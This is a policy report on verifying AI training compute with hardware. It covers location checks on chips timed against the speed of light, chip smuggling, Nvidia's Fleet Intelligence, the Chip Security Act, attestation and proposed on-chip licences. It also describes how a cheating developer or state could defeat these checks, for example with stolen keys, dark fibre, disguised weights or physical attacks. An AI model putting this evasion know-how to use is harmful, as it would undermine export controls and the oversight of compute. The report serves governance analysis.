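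The inspector must also confirm that the identifier belongs to the chip. A printed serial number is easy to copy, so a better test is to have the chip sign a message with a secret key stored inside it, as the next section explains. Unique keys also stop an owner from getting the same chips counted twice by moving them between two sites.

### Where chips go missing

A register would have to work even when smugglers try to evade it. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia. Somebody then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000.

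Bloomberg recently found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, in a Shanghai data centre. According to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, the manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped those servers to a customer in Malaysia. The factory's records were accurate, but they didn't show where the servers went after the first sale.

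Counting chips once is also not enough, because even a perfect count establishes only where they were on the day of the visit. The non-profit C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying the company had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips. Huang had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was taking place (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

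An auditor therefore needs a way to check locations between visits.

### Timing a chip's reply

GPS can locate a chip to within 3 to 100 metres in most cases, but IAPS notes that its signals may not reach the inside of a data centre and that equipment costing about $200 can fake them. Methods that look for nearby phone masts or wifi routers can also be manipulated and usually require an antenna on the chip. IAPS prefers to measure how long a message takes to travel to the chip and back. This locates a chip only to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres, but a cheat can't make the chip seem closer than it is, because signals can't travel faster than light.

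The check has four steps:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which identifies the chip that replied.
4. The auditor converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

If t is the round-trip time and c the speed of light, the distance d between the chip and the landmark satisfies:

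d ≤ c × t / 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum. Singapore and Shenzhen are about 2,600 kilometres apart, so a signal needs at least 17 milliseconds for the round trip. If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore in less than that, it is not in Shenzhen. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable.

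A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore, could reply over a straight cable in about 3 milliseconds. That leaves 14 milliseconds for winding cables, network equipment and signing. The limit depends on which places the auditor wants to rule out. The Chinese island of Hainan is just under 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so ruling it out as well requires a reply in under 13 milliseconds.

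A fast reply proves that a chip is near the server that contacted it, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply proves very little, since the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or the owner may have delayed the reply. The check therefore suits an owner who wants to prove that a chip is where it should be, but it cannot prove that a chip has left a place.

For the same reason, landmarks have to be close to the chips. Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 150 kilometres to the maximum distance. If a data centre is 100 kilometres from a closed border, its chips would have to respond to a landmark right beside it in under 0.7 milliseconds to show that they have not crossed the border. Signing the response could take that long by itself, so an auditor would probably have to visit such sites.

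IAPS warns that a smuggler could use dark fibre, a private cable that avoids the detours and congestion of the public internet. Whether this works depends on the auditor's limit on reply time. Suppose replies from Shenzhen normally take 45 milliseconds and the auditor accepts anything under 40. A chip in Shenzhen would then pass if it used a private line that took 30. It would still fail the 17-millisecond limit, since even a perfect cable needs 26. However, the stricter limit will also fail more correctly located chips on slow connections, which will then need another check.

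The cost seems modest. IAPS expected a software-only anti-smuggling system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer gives another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher estimate is small beside the $1 billion of Nvidia chips that, according to a Financial Times investigation, reached China in three months. A demonstration with H100s used ordinary rented cloud servers as landmarks, so some of the new servers may be unnecessary.

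### Stolen keys and chip fingerprints

The signature stops a smuggler from simply using a computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. That computer would have to forward each random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply, and the delay would reveal the distance. The deception works only if the Singapore computer has the chip's key. An attacker with the chip in a laboratory might extract the key and copy it to that computer, which could then send the landmark fast replies with valid signatures while the chip was being used in China.

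Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by its physical peculiarities instead of its key. Manufacturing leaves every chip slightly different, and a suitable test can detect small differences in how chips behave. In tests they call small-scale, their proof of concept recognised previously measured chips with an accuracy of "up to 100%". Their abstract does not give the number of chips.

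That number matters because a method that makes no mistakes in 100 trials could still have a true error rate as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Across 100,000 chips, that rate would produce 3,000 mistaken identifications in each round of checks. "Up to" also suggests that some tests did worse. Fingerprinting would have to tell apart very large numbers of chips of the same model, after years of wear and at different temperatures, and it would need a trusted first measurement of each chip, presumably at the factory. An attacker might also learn to imitate a fingerprint. Fingerprinting addresses a real weakness, but the evidence for it is preliminary.

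Stolen keys matter most in an audit between rival states, which have the laboratories needed to steal them. The verifier can rely on the distance limit without trusting anyone on the other side, as long as it controls the landmark and its clock, but it still needs that trust to know which chip replied.

### Silent chips and distant customers

A chip that is switched off cannot reply to a landmark server, and the auditor cannot tell from the missing reply whether the chip is broken, in storage or being smuggled. An auditor needs a rule for this, such as requiring the owner to show an inspector any chip that has not replied for a month. IAPS suggests treating a missing reply as a reason to investigate, particularly if the chip used to report its location and then stopped.

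A chip's location also does not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing anything. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), American rules against this kind of remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. The rules rely on cloud companies to check their customers, because the signal delay between a landmark and a chip is the same whoever rents the chip.

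The delay also does not depend on what the chip is running. If all 16,000 of a developer's registered chips reply promptly from the declared site, the auditor can use 16,000 as the number of chips in the hardware formula, at least for that site. But the auditor cannot tell from the replies whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, which began as a tool for managing data centres, is the nearest thing to a working location register. According to Nvidia (2026), the customer installs a small program on each server, and the program sends data on the chips' use, temperature, faults and software to Nvidia's cloud. A dashboard there gives the customer an inventory of its chips across all its sites. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that outsiders can examine it.

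Nvidia's monitoring service was optional for customers when it first appeared in December 2025. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that smugglers would decline to use it. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in South-East Asia now had to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings better access to scarce chips. The software can't switch chips off, so it doesn't settle the separate dispute over kill switches.

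Nvidia went further on 30 November, a day before Huang was due to answer questions in the House of Representatives. It said it "will require" companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use Fleet Intelligence, according to Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. They would use the tool to prove the identity and location of their hardware to auditors from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control office. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* adds that the service covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

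Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain how the audits would establish location, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no enforcement procedure or penalty either. Earlier reports said the software estimates location from network delays, which helps honest customers find their own machines but may not be reliable if a customer tries to falsify the location.

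The protection also varies with the age of the chip. TecnoAndroid reports that the service covers three generations of chips but offers cryptographic attestation, the signed proof of identity, only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the oldest generation, Hopper, which includes the H100, the auditor relies more on software that runs on the owner's servers.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, from all manufacturers, so the 100,000 covered are about one in 200. The new requirement should raise that number, but it applies to foreign neoclouds, so it would not help a compute audit of an American developer that owns its chips. The choice of auditor also raises the question of whether Nvidia should collect the evidence at all, given what it earns from selling the chips.

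### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make location checks a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would require the Commerce Department to put location verification in place for advanced AI chips and to study further safeguards. Manufacturers would have to report credible information about diversion.

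By November the Senate had written the bill into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 the sponsors got the last approval they needed to keep it in the final version, from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. It was not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

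Eastland describes the requirement as a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The word "or" gives the Commerce Department considerable freedom over which mechanisms to accept. A signed reply to a landmark would presumably qualify, but so might a dashboard like Nvidia's, which is much easier to spoof. Because the requirement covers only exports, it would not create a register of chips inside the United States, where many of the largest developers keep theirs.

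Supporters of location checks say that the Bureau of Industry and Security has very limited resources for tracing shipments through chains of foreign companies, and that automatic checks would help it decide where to look first. IAPS also argues that location checks could help trade, because a government that can verify individual chips has less need for bans on whole countries. That argument became stronger in November 2026, when Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

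The chip industry has raised several objections. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another trade body, called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a review of their feasibility before Congress legislated. The original bill allowed 180 days from enactment, but major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, replied that the necessary key is already inside Nvidia's processors. IAPS estimated that the work could take as little as six months, about what the bill allowed.

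The objection that chip tracking may be infeasible looks weaker since Nvidia's announcement. Eastland notes that an industry group including Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, and Nvidia now plans to require a form of it from its customers. But nobody has shown that any version works against an owner with the skill and motive to defeat it.

The objection about foreign trust is harder to answer. Governments and companies abroad may not want chips that report their location to an American company or agency, and some could turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Transformer reported in 2025 that Huawei's chips were still far behind in quality and quantity, which limits how many customers can switch. But the objection still matters for international audits, because China is unlikely to accept a location system whose keys and landmarks Americans control. A treaty would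 need landmarks that both sides run or inspect.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, argued in 2025 that location checks are worth having only while the American government wants to restrict China's access to chips. He doubted that it would want to for much longer. Congress has since moved towards tighter restrictions. His objection matters less to a compute audit than to export policy, because an auditor of training compute would need to know where chips are even if export controls ended.

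### Data centres on no list

Factory registration works for chips not yet made, but millions of others are already in use, and an agreement would have to begin by asking their owners to declare them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verification is most likely to fail at this step, because checking the declarations means finding sites that somebody may want to hide.

Public information identifies the owners of most chips but the locations of far fewer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown parties. Its catalogue of data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the chips, or about 3 million, partly because Epoch set out to list only large sites. At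 least 12 million chips therefore have a known owner but no confirmed address. A regulator can demand the addresses from companies under its jurisdiction, but a rival state has to find the sites itself.

Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. Joshua Clymer, a researcher, built a program to recognise them. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts supplies roughly 10,000 H100s, which fit in a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are unusual on buildings that small. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

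The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's description of smaller sites and the time each site would take to reach the European and American thresholds, assuming H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Chips at the site | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 29 days | 10 months |
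| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years | 80 years |

Satellites work fairly well for policing a limit of 10^26, because a site too small to recognise by satellite would need most of a year or longer to reach it. A limit of 10^25 is much harder to police, because 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could pass it in ten months. Some proposals would require far more monitoring, and one of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would cover any cluster of 16 or more H100s, which is two servers. The problem gets worse as each new generation of chips fits more computing into 10 megawatts and as algorithms become more efficient.

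Electricity records have the same weakness, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. A 2023 estimate, which is probably low, puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough that an inspector could conceivably visit them all. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other commercial customers use as much electricity. The verifier also needs the electricity company's cooperation to use its records, and permission to fly over a site for a closer look, but can use satellites without either.

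Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open study with a small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The figure also depends on nobody trying to hide the site. A state that disguised the cooling equipment might conceal more than 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 chips, though they think one that large would be difficult to hide.

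Sales records also limit how many chips anyone could hide, since nobody can hide more than the records leave unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further tracing. That is far too many to rule out a serious secret training run, because a tenth of them could exceed 10^26 FLOP in a month. The register would have to become much more complete to do so.

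Until then, informants may be the best source of information on smaller sites. In May 2026, the US Senate passed a bill that would pay for tips about smuggled chips and sent it to the House. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that informants would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, the same range the American financial regulator pays, and that officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. However, smaller sites employ fewer people who could report them, so tips about them are also less likely.

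## Having a chip report what it runs

The location check in the previous section works because a chip can sign a random number with a secret key. A chip can also use a similar key to sign a list of the software it has loaded, which is called attestation. Cloud customers can use attestation to check a rented machine before sending it private data. Baker and colleagues base their first layer, security features in the chips, on attestation. This layer gives the closest view of the work because it examines code and data inside the chip, while verifiers using network taps and sensors must infer them from outside. It also requires the most trust in the chip's maker.

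### From a secret key to a signed report

Nvidia has published few details of how its chips produce these reports. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process for the H100 from patents, driver code and their own experiments. In outline, it has six steps:

1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip's fuses, where nobody can change it, and signs a certificate stating that the chip is genuine.
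2. When the chip starts, a permanent built-in program checks that Nvidia signed the next piece of firmware before running it, and each piece then checks the one after it. This is secure boot.
3. The chip takes a hash, known as a measurement, of each piece it loads. It combines some of these measurements with its secret key to make the key that will sign the report, so a chip with altered firmware would sign with a different key.
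4. The verifier sends a new random number, the challenge.
5. The chip returns the measurements and the random number with its signature.
6. The verifier traces the signature back to Nvidia through five certificates, asks an Nvidia service whether it has withdrawn any of them, and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

The secret key and the circuits that protect it are the chip's root of trust, because every later step depends on them.

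| Step | What it establishes | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Key and certificate | The reply comes from a chip that Nvidia made | Nvidia's protection of its own signing keys and of the chips' keys |
| Secure boot | The chip started with firmware that Nvidia approved | Nvidia's decision about what to approve, and the built-in program |
| Measurement | Which versions the chip loaded | The firmware that takes the measurements |
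| Challenge | The reply is new and not a recording | Only the verifier's own random numbers |
| Signed reply | Nobody altered the report on its way | The chip's ability to keep its key from its owner |
| Reference values | The loaded versions match the published ones | Whoever publishes the values |

The first firmware to run has to measure itself, so if it is malicious, it could report the expected hash and then do something else. Baker and colleagues suggest that ruling this out may require opening a chip and scanning the memory that stores its first program.

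Nvidia's reference values cover its own firmware and drivers, but not the developer's training program. To recognise that program in a report, the verifier needs someone it trusts to read the code and compute the expected hash.

### Confidential computing

A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. Confidential computing means running work inside one. Nvidia first offered it on Hopper, the H100's generation.

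An Nvidia chip cannot report what it runs without a host processor from Intel or AMD. The job starts on that processor, inside a protected virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own encrypted memory. The virtual machine encrypts code and data before sending them to the Nvidia chip, which decrypts them in a part of its memory that a firewall blocks the rest of the server from accessing. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt that memory, but its successor, the B100, does.

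Before using the AI chip, the virtual machine requests the signed report described above and checks it. The two then set up keys to encrypt the traffic between them. An outside verifier also needs a second report, signed with a key from Intel or AMD, which shows that the virtual machine is genuine. The verifier therefore has to trust two manufacturers, and Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who takes over the virtual machine also undermines the AI chip's protection.

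The team also tested the H100's firewall by trying to read 4.2 million control addresses from outside. About 333,000 returned a value with the protection off, compared with 1,042 with it on. Nvidia has not documented what those 1,042 addresses do. Encryption covered most commands and data on the routes between processor and chip that the team could inspect. Some coordinating signals remained exposed, and an attacker who controlled the server could in some cases use them to interfere with operations. The team could not assess the route that carries training programs and their data, because Nvidia keeps that software closed.

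Engineers designed these features to protect a customer from the owner of a machine. In a compute audit, the developer may be both customer and owner. It chooses the software inside the protected area, and the isolation keeps the verifier out as effectively as it would a dishonest cloud company. Encryption alone therefore gives the verifier no evidence, but the signed reports do. The isolation becomes useful to the verifier when both sides agree on a program to run inside it, such as a confidential test of a model.

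### Protecting thousands of linked chips

A large training run needs protection both inside the chips and on the links between them. When several H100s work together in confidential mode, the fast links between them carry unencrypted data. Gu and colleagues attribute the lack of encryption to concerns about speed. The Blackwell generation encrypts these links. Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 AI chips and 36 host processors in one rack, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them. Nvidia describes it as the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack.

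A cluster of 16,000 such chips would fill more than 220 racks. The verifier would need reports from all the chips and some assurance that they belonged to the same job. In a talk at CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, Nvidia said that one of the challenges with a single rack is attesting dozens of chips and switches as one trusted system. Nvidia also promised a method for linking several machines.

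The protection slows the work somewhat, mainly when data moves between chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used a server with eight B200 chips to run the same jobs with and without the protection. Both work at Confidential.ai, and they measured speed, not security. Answering requests was about 1 to 3 per cent slower with well-tuned software and 30 to 40 per cent slower with standard software. Training took 10 to 13 per cent longer with 16-bit numbers and 24 per cent longer with an 8-bit format.

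Tests on a single H100 gave higher figures. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that requests took about 21 per cent longer with one model and 27 to 30 per cent longer with another. Some of the difference may come from software settings, since they had a large effect on the B200.

A 13 per cent slowdown would lengthen a 66-day training run to about 75 days. An auditor estimating compute from chip-hours would have to lower the assumed utilisation from 40 per cent to about 35 per cent. Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, and the slowdown is probably greater for a large run. They note that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between AI chips in different servers, so the data has to take a slower route through the host processors.

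### Following one workload certificate

An attestation report describes the software on a machine, while a workload certificate would describe a job by linking its inputs to its outputs. Baker and colleagues outline how AI chips could produce such certificates if secure boot is at least tamper-evident. Their outline can apply to the sample claim that a developer trained a model with less than X FLOP and that the model passed test Y before release.

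The developer loads the training job with a declaration in a fixed format. The declaration states that the job is training and lists the memory locations that will hold the weights and the data. The chip's system software, which secure boot keeps in place, hashes the training code, the data and the starting weights.

During the run, the system software checks the developer's declaration against what the chips do. Without this check, the developer could declare a harmless model and disguise the real weights as some other kind of output. In training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their results to update the weights, so the software can check whether the data moving between them fits the declared model.

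When training ends, the chips sign a certificate that links the hashes of the code, data and starting weights to a hash of the finished weights. The certificate can also include the number of chip-hours the job used. A long run would need many certificates. Failures interrupted Llama 3's training every three hours, and at that rate a 66-day run would restart from saved weights about 530 times. The verifier has to check that each stretch began with the weights that the previous one saved.

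The evaluation runs as a separate job. The system software hashes the model it loads, runs test Y and signs a certificate containing the hash and the result. If the hash matches the one on the training certificate, the developer tested the model it trained. The claim also says that the test came before the release. The evaluation certificate includes a random number from the verifier, which shows that the test ran after the verifier sent the number. If the verifier receives this certificate before the release date, the test finished in time.

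The verifier still has to connect the tested model to the one users get. The chips that run the model for users could sign a certificate for each answer, containing hashes of the request, the answer and the model's weights. Developers often compress a model before offering it to users, which changes its hash, so the compression would need its own certificate.

A dishonest developer could withhold a certificate that revealed a breach. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip keep a count of its certificates in storage that the developer cannot reset. If the count is 41 and the developer hands over 40, one is missing. The verifier can also look for unexplained chip-hours, as in the accounts described earlier. A developer could also cheat by adding chips without the certificate software to a cluster and routing work through them. To prevent this, each compliant chip could require a signed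 certificate from the others before exchanging data with them.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found no vendor offering certificates for individual answers and rated the idea as still needing research and development. The closest products came from Anthropic and Google, which sign parts of a model's intermediate reasoning but not the whole path from request to answer. Baker and colleagues mention a limited 2023 open-source version of workload certificates.

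### Why loading the right software is not enough

Without such certificates, an auditor can learn what software a machine loaded but not what happened afterwards. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes current reports as snapshots of a protected area's initial state. The code inside can add hashes of its inputs and outputs, but an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running code could replace the weights or divert requests to a smaller model, and the report would still look correct. Researchers have found flaws of this kind in widely used machine-learning software.

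The EVOLVE prototype rewrites a program so that a monitor checks its writes to memory, except some that cannot affect the result. The monitor keeps a marker that stays at 1 while only the requested operation touches the output and drops to 0 after any violation. The machine then signs the marker and hashes of the input and output. On an Intel processor, requests took 1.07 times as long for decision trees, a simple kind of model, and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. These models are tiny compared with a frontier language model, so the slowdown for a large training run is unknown.

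Even a perfect record of what a chip ran could mislead a verifier who did not examine the code. Suppose a developer trains a forbidden model elsewhere, hides its weights in a file labelled as training data, and writes a supposed training program that copies them out. The certificate would correctly link the program and the file to the finished weights, although no training took place on those chips. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier check the code and data for such tricks, but how to do this reliably is still a research problem.

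The rule itself may require further evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes certificates that measure the amount of computation, certificates that identify the kind of work, and certificates that establish details such as what the training data contained. Verifying the "less than X" part of the sample claim requires measuring computation and identifying the kind of work done on the developer's other chips, to rule out a falsely labelled run. Even an accurate list of loaded software provides neither.

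### Trust in the manufacturer

Nvidia is involved in every step of its attestation process except the challenge. Anyone who stole its certificate-signing keys could pass off a fake chip as genuine. Nvidia, or a government able to compel it, could approve firmware that signs false reports, and secure boot would accept it because the firmware's signature would be valid.

Baker and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this dependence. The parties could transfer the authority to approve firmware from the manufacturer to somebody they both accept. They could produce the reference values together by simulating a correct start-up. To look for changes made at the factory, they could take a random sample of chips apart layer by layer and compare them with the disclosed design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and this examination destroys it. The verifier would also have to check that the disclosed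 design contained no backdoor, since a chip built exactly to a backdoored design would pass the comparison.

Manufacturers also make honest mistakes. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but usually not flaws in the circuits. If a circuit flaw meant replacing 4 million H100s, about as many data-centre chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, the new chips would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

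Security experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues often recommended a separate part of the chip reserved for security, which leading AI chips lacked. Such a part is simpler and therefore easier to protect. But one expert said that researchers had broken the security of every such part they had obtained, so adding one would reduce the risk without removing it.

Nvidia's AI chips from before Hopper have no confidential computing, and software can't add a secret key that wasn't built in at the factory. Hopper chips can produce signed reports, though Fleet Intelligence does not use those reports. Google, Huawei and the British chipmaker Graphcore have built or announced versions of confidential computing for their own chips, so a verifier checking a fleet with chips from several makers would have to assess several systems.

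### Physical access

In 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech defeated leading trusted execution environments from Intel and AMD with physical access to the machines. Nvidia's protection depends on those host processors, and SecurityWeek reported that the researchers could also defeat Nvidia's attestation, allowing AI work to run without the protection described in the attestation report.

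Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same view and planned no fix, and that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research.

That position is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings, but it is much less reassuring in a compute audit, where the party under suspicion may own the building. A prover with a stolen key could sign any report. Matching each report to a registered chip limits the damage, because the prover would have to steal keys from many machines to falsify the records of a large run.

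### Which opponents the reports can handle

Signed reports work best against one of Ansari's three kinds of opponent, a company that cheats only through software. They can give a domestic regulator good evidence that the company's newer chips are genuine and loaded approved firmware. The evidence is stronger when an independent cloud provider holds the machines, because the developer has no easy physical access. If the developer owns the machines, the regulator has to rely partly on inspections and the threat of prosecution. Even in the best case, the reports do not show how much compute went into a model, so the regulator still needs the chip counts and chip-hour records described earlier.

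Reports from chips are not enough on their own against a well-resourced group in a permissive country, because such a group has the kind of physical access that defeated the protection in 2025. Cameras and tamper-evident seals would help if inspectors could check them often enough.

Signed reports are weakest between rival states, because the state under audit can attack its chips physically and may also control their manufacturer. Baker and colleagues think existing chips may be secure enough, but expect that without a major effort they will have flaws that cannot be repaired. They suggest that states could start with methods that are closer to ready and adopt on-chip reports later, once both sides have had time to examine the designs and replace insecure chips.

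## Adding meters and licences to chips

A signed report from one of today's chips lists the software the chip loaded, but does not count or limit the chip's operations. Several proposals would add such functions to the hardware. A meter would count the work a chip does, and a licence would permit a fixed amount of work and then expire. A limit on connections between chips would stop them from forming a large cluster. A programmable checker would check each job against rules that could change.

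Each function has a version that only reports and a version that can stop the chip.

| Function | If it only reports | If it can stop the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Counting FLOP | Signs a total for the auditor | Halts a training run at a set total |
| Licensing | Records how much work each licence covered | Slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out |
| Limiting links | Lists the chips in a cluster | Refuses to exchange data with further chips |
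| Checking rules | Certifies that a job met the rules | Blocks a job that breaks them |

An audit needs only the reporting versions. The stopping versions cause most of the political trouble, but they appeal to people who worry that inspectors will discover a forbidden run only after the developer has copied the weights.

### From a chip's total to a model's total

Measuring a model's training compute means adding up its operations across thousands of chips, each of which may also work on other jobs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching a signed receipt to every intermediate result that one chip passes to another. The receipt records how many operations went into the result. Tracing the receipts back to the random starting weights gives the total for the finished model.

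The receipts must also record where the operations took place, or the sum will count some of them twice. Suppose chip A performs 100 operations and sends the result to chips B and C. B and C each perform 50 more, then combine their results. Their receipts both include A's 100 operations, so adding them gives 300, but the true total is 200. Once the chips have the right total, they can report just a bound, such as "less than X FLOP", so that the auditor doesn't learn the exact figure.

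### Limits on linking chips

Limits on linking chips are based on the assumption that a large training run needs very fast connections. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes two kinds of limit. In a fixed set, the chips in a pod exchange data freely with each other but have only a slow connection to anything outside. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any chip that contacts it and refuses to connect to more than a permitted number, which a regulator can change with a signed message. Replacing broken chips is harder in a fixed set, because the pod is supposed to reject new chips.

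According to Ansari, the American export-control office once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte per second for communication outside the pod. The fast links between H100s carry up to 900 gigabytes per second. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 gigabytes. One copy would cross the fast link in under a second but take about 13 minutes to leave the pod. Ordinary training across pods would be impractically slow, because chips exchange updates after every step.

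However, INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, was trained across continents with updates exchanged only once every 38 minutes. A 13-minute delay would slow such training but not stop it. It is unclear whether the method works for models forty times larger, but the limit looks much less secure than it would have a few years ago. Ansari rates built-in limits on linking chips as speculative.

A cheat might also need to alter only a few devices, which could carry combined updates between pods that appear to be separate. A licence is harder to defeat in this respect, because the owner has to unlock every chip.

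### Reusing the counters that chips already have

The cheapest meter would use counters that already exist. Ansari cites a RAND report's finding that the H100 counts its operations, instructions, memory accesses and link traffic, and measures its power draw. New firmware could sign these readings or compare them with a maximum set in a licence.

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), James Petrie describes a licence that counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. All AI chips can keep track of them, and most probably have several clocks that the firmware could compare to detect tampering. The scheme, known as offline licensing, has five steps:

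1. The regulator signs a licence that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of cycles.
2. When the chip starts or uses up its allowance, its firmware looks in permanent memory for an unused licence.
3. The firmware checks the regulator's signature, the chip's identity and the serial number.
4. It adds the granted cycles to the allowance and subtracts them as the chip works.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another licence.

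Each licence names one chip, so an owner can't use it on others, and its serial number prevents reuse on the same chip. Counting clock cycles gives only an upper limit on the FLOP performed, because the clock keeps running while a chip waits for data. At the usual utilisation, the true figure would be 20 to 60 per cent of that limit.

In RAND's version, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A cluster of 16,000 H100s that normally reaches the European threshold in 18 days would then need about five years. Intel already sells licences that unlock processor features.

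Ansari considers reused counters the weakest of the three main designs against a determined opponent, because firmware can access them and their makers intended them for debugging. An attacker who disturbs the voltage during the signature check could load altered firmware, which would leave both the count and the licence of little use. Chips on sale contain the counters, but Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototype of an on-chip mechanism for governance. The design suits a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative cloud companies, which have little reason to attack their own chips.

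### Petrie's security blocks

The firmware design has a single licence check, so an attacker only has to defeat that one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of checks, carried out by small circuits called security blocks. These would sit among the chip's ordinary circuits, and each would control a minor but necessary function, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right.

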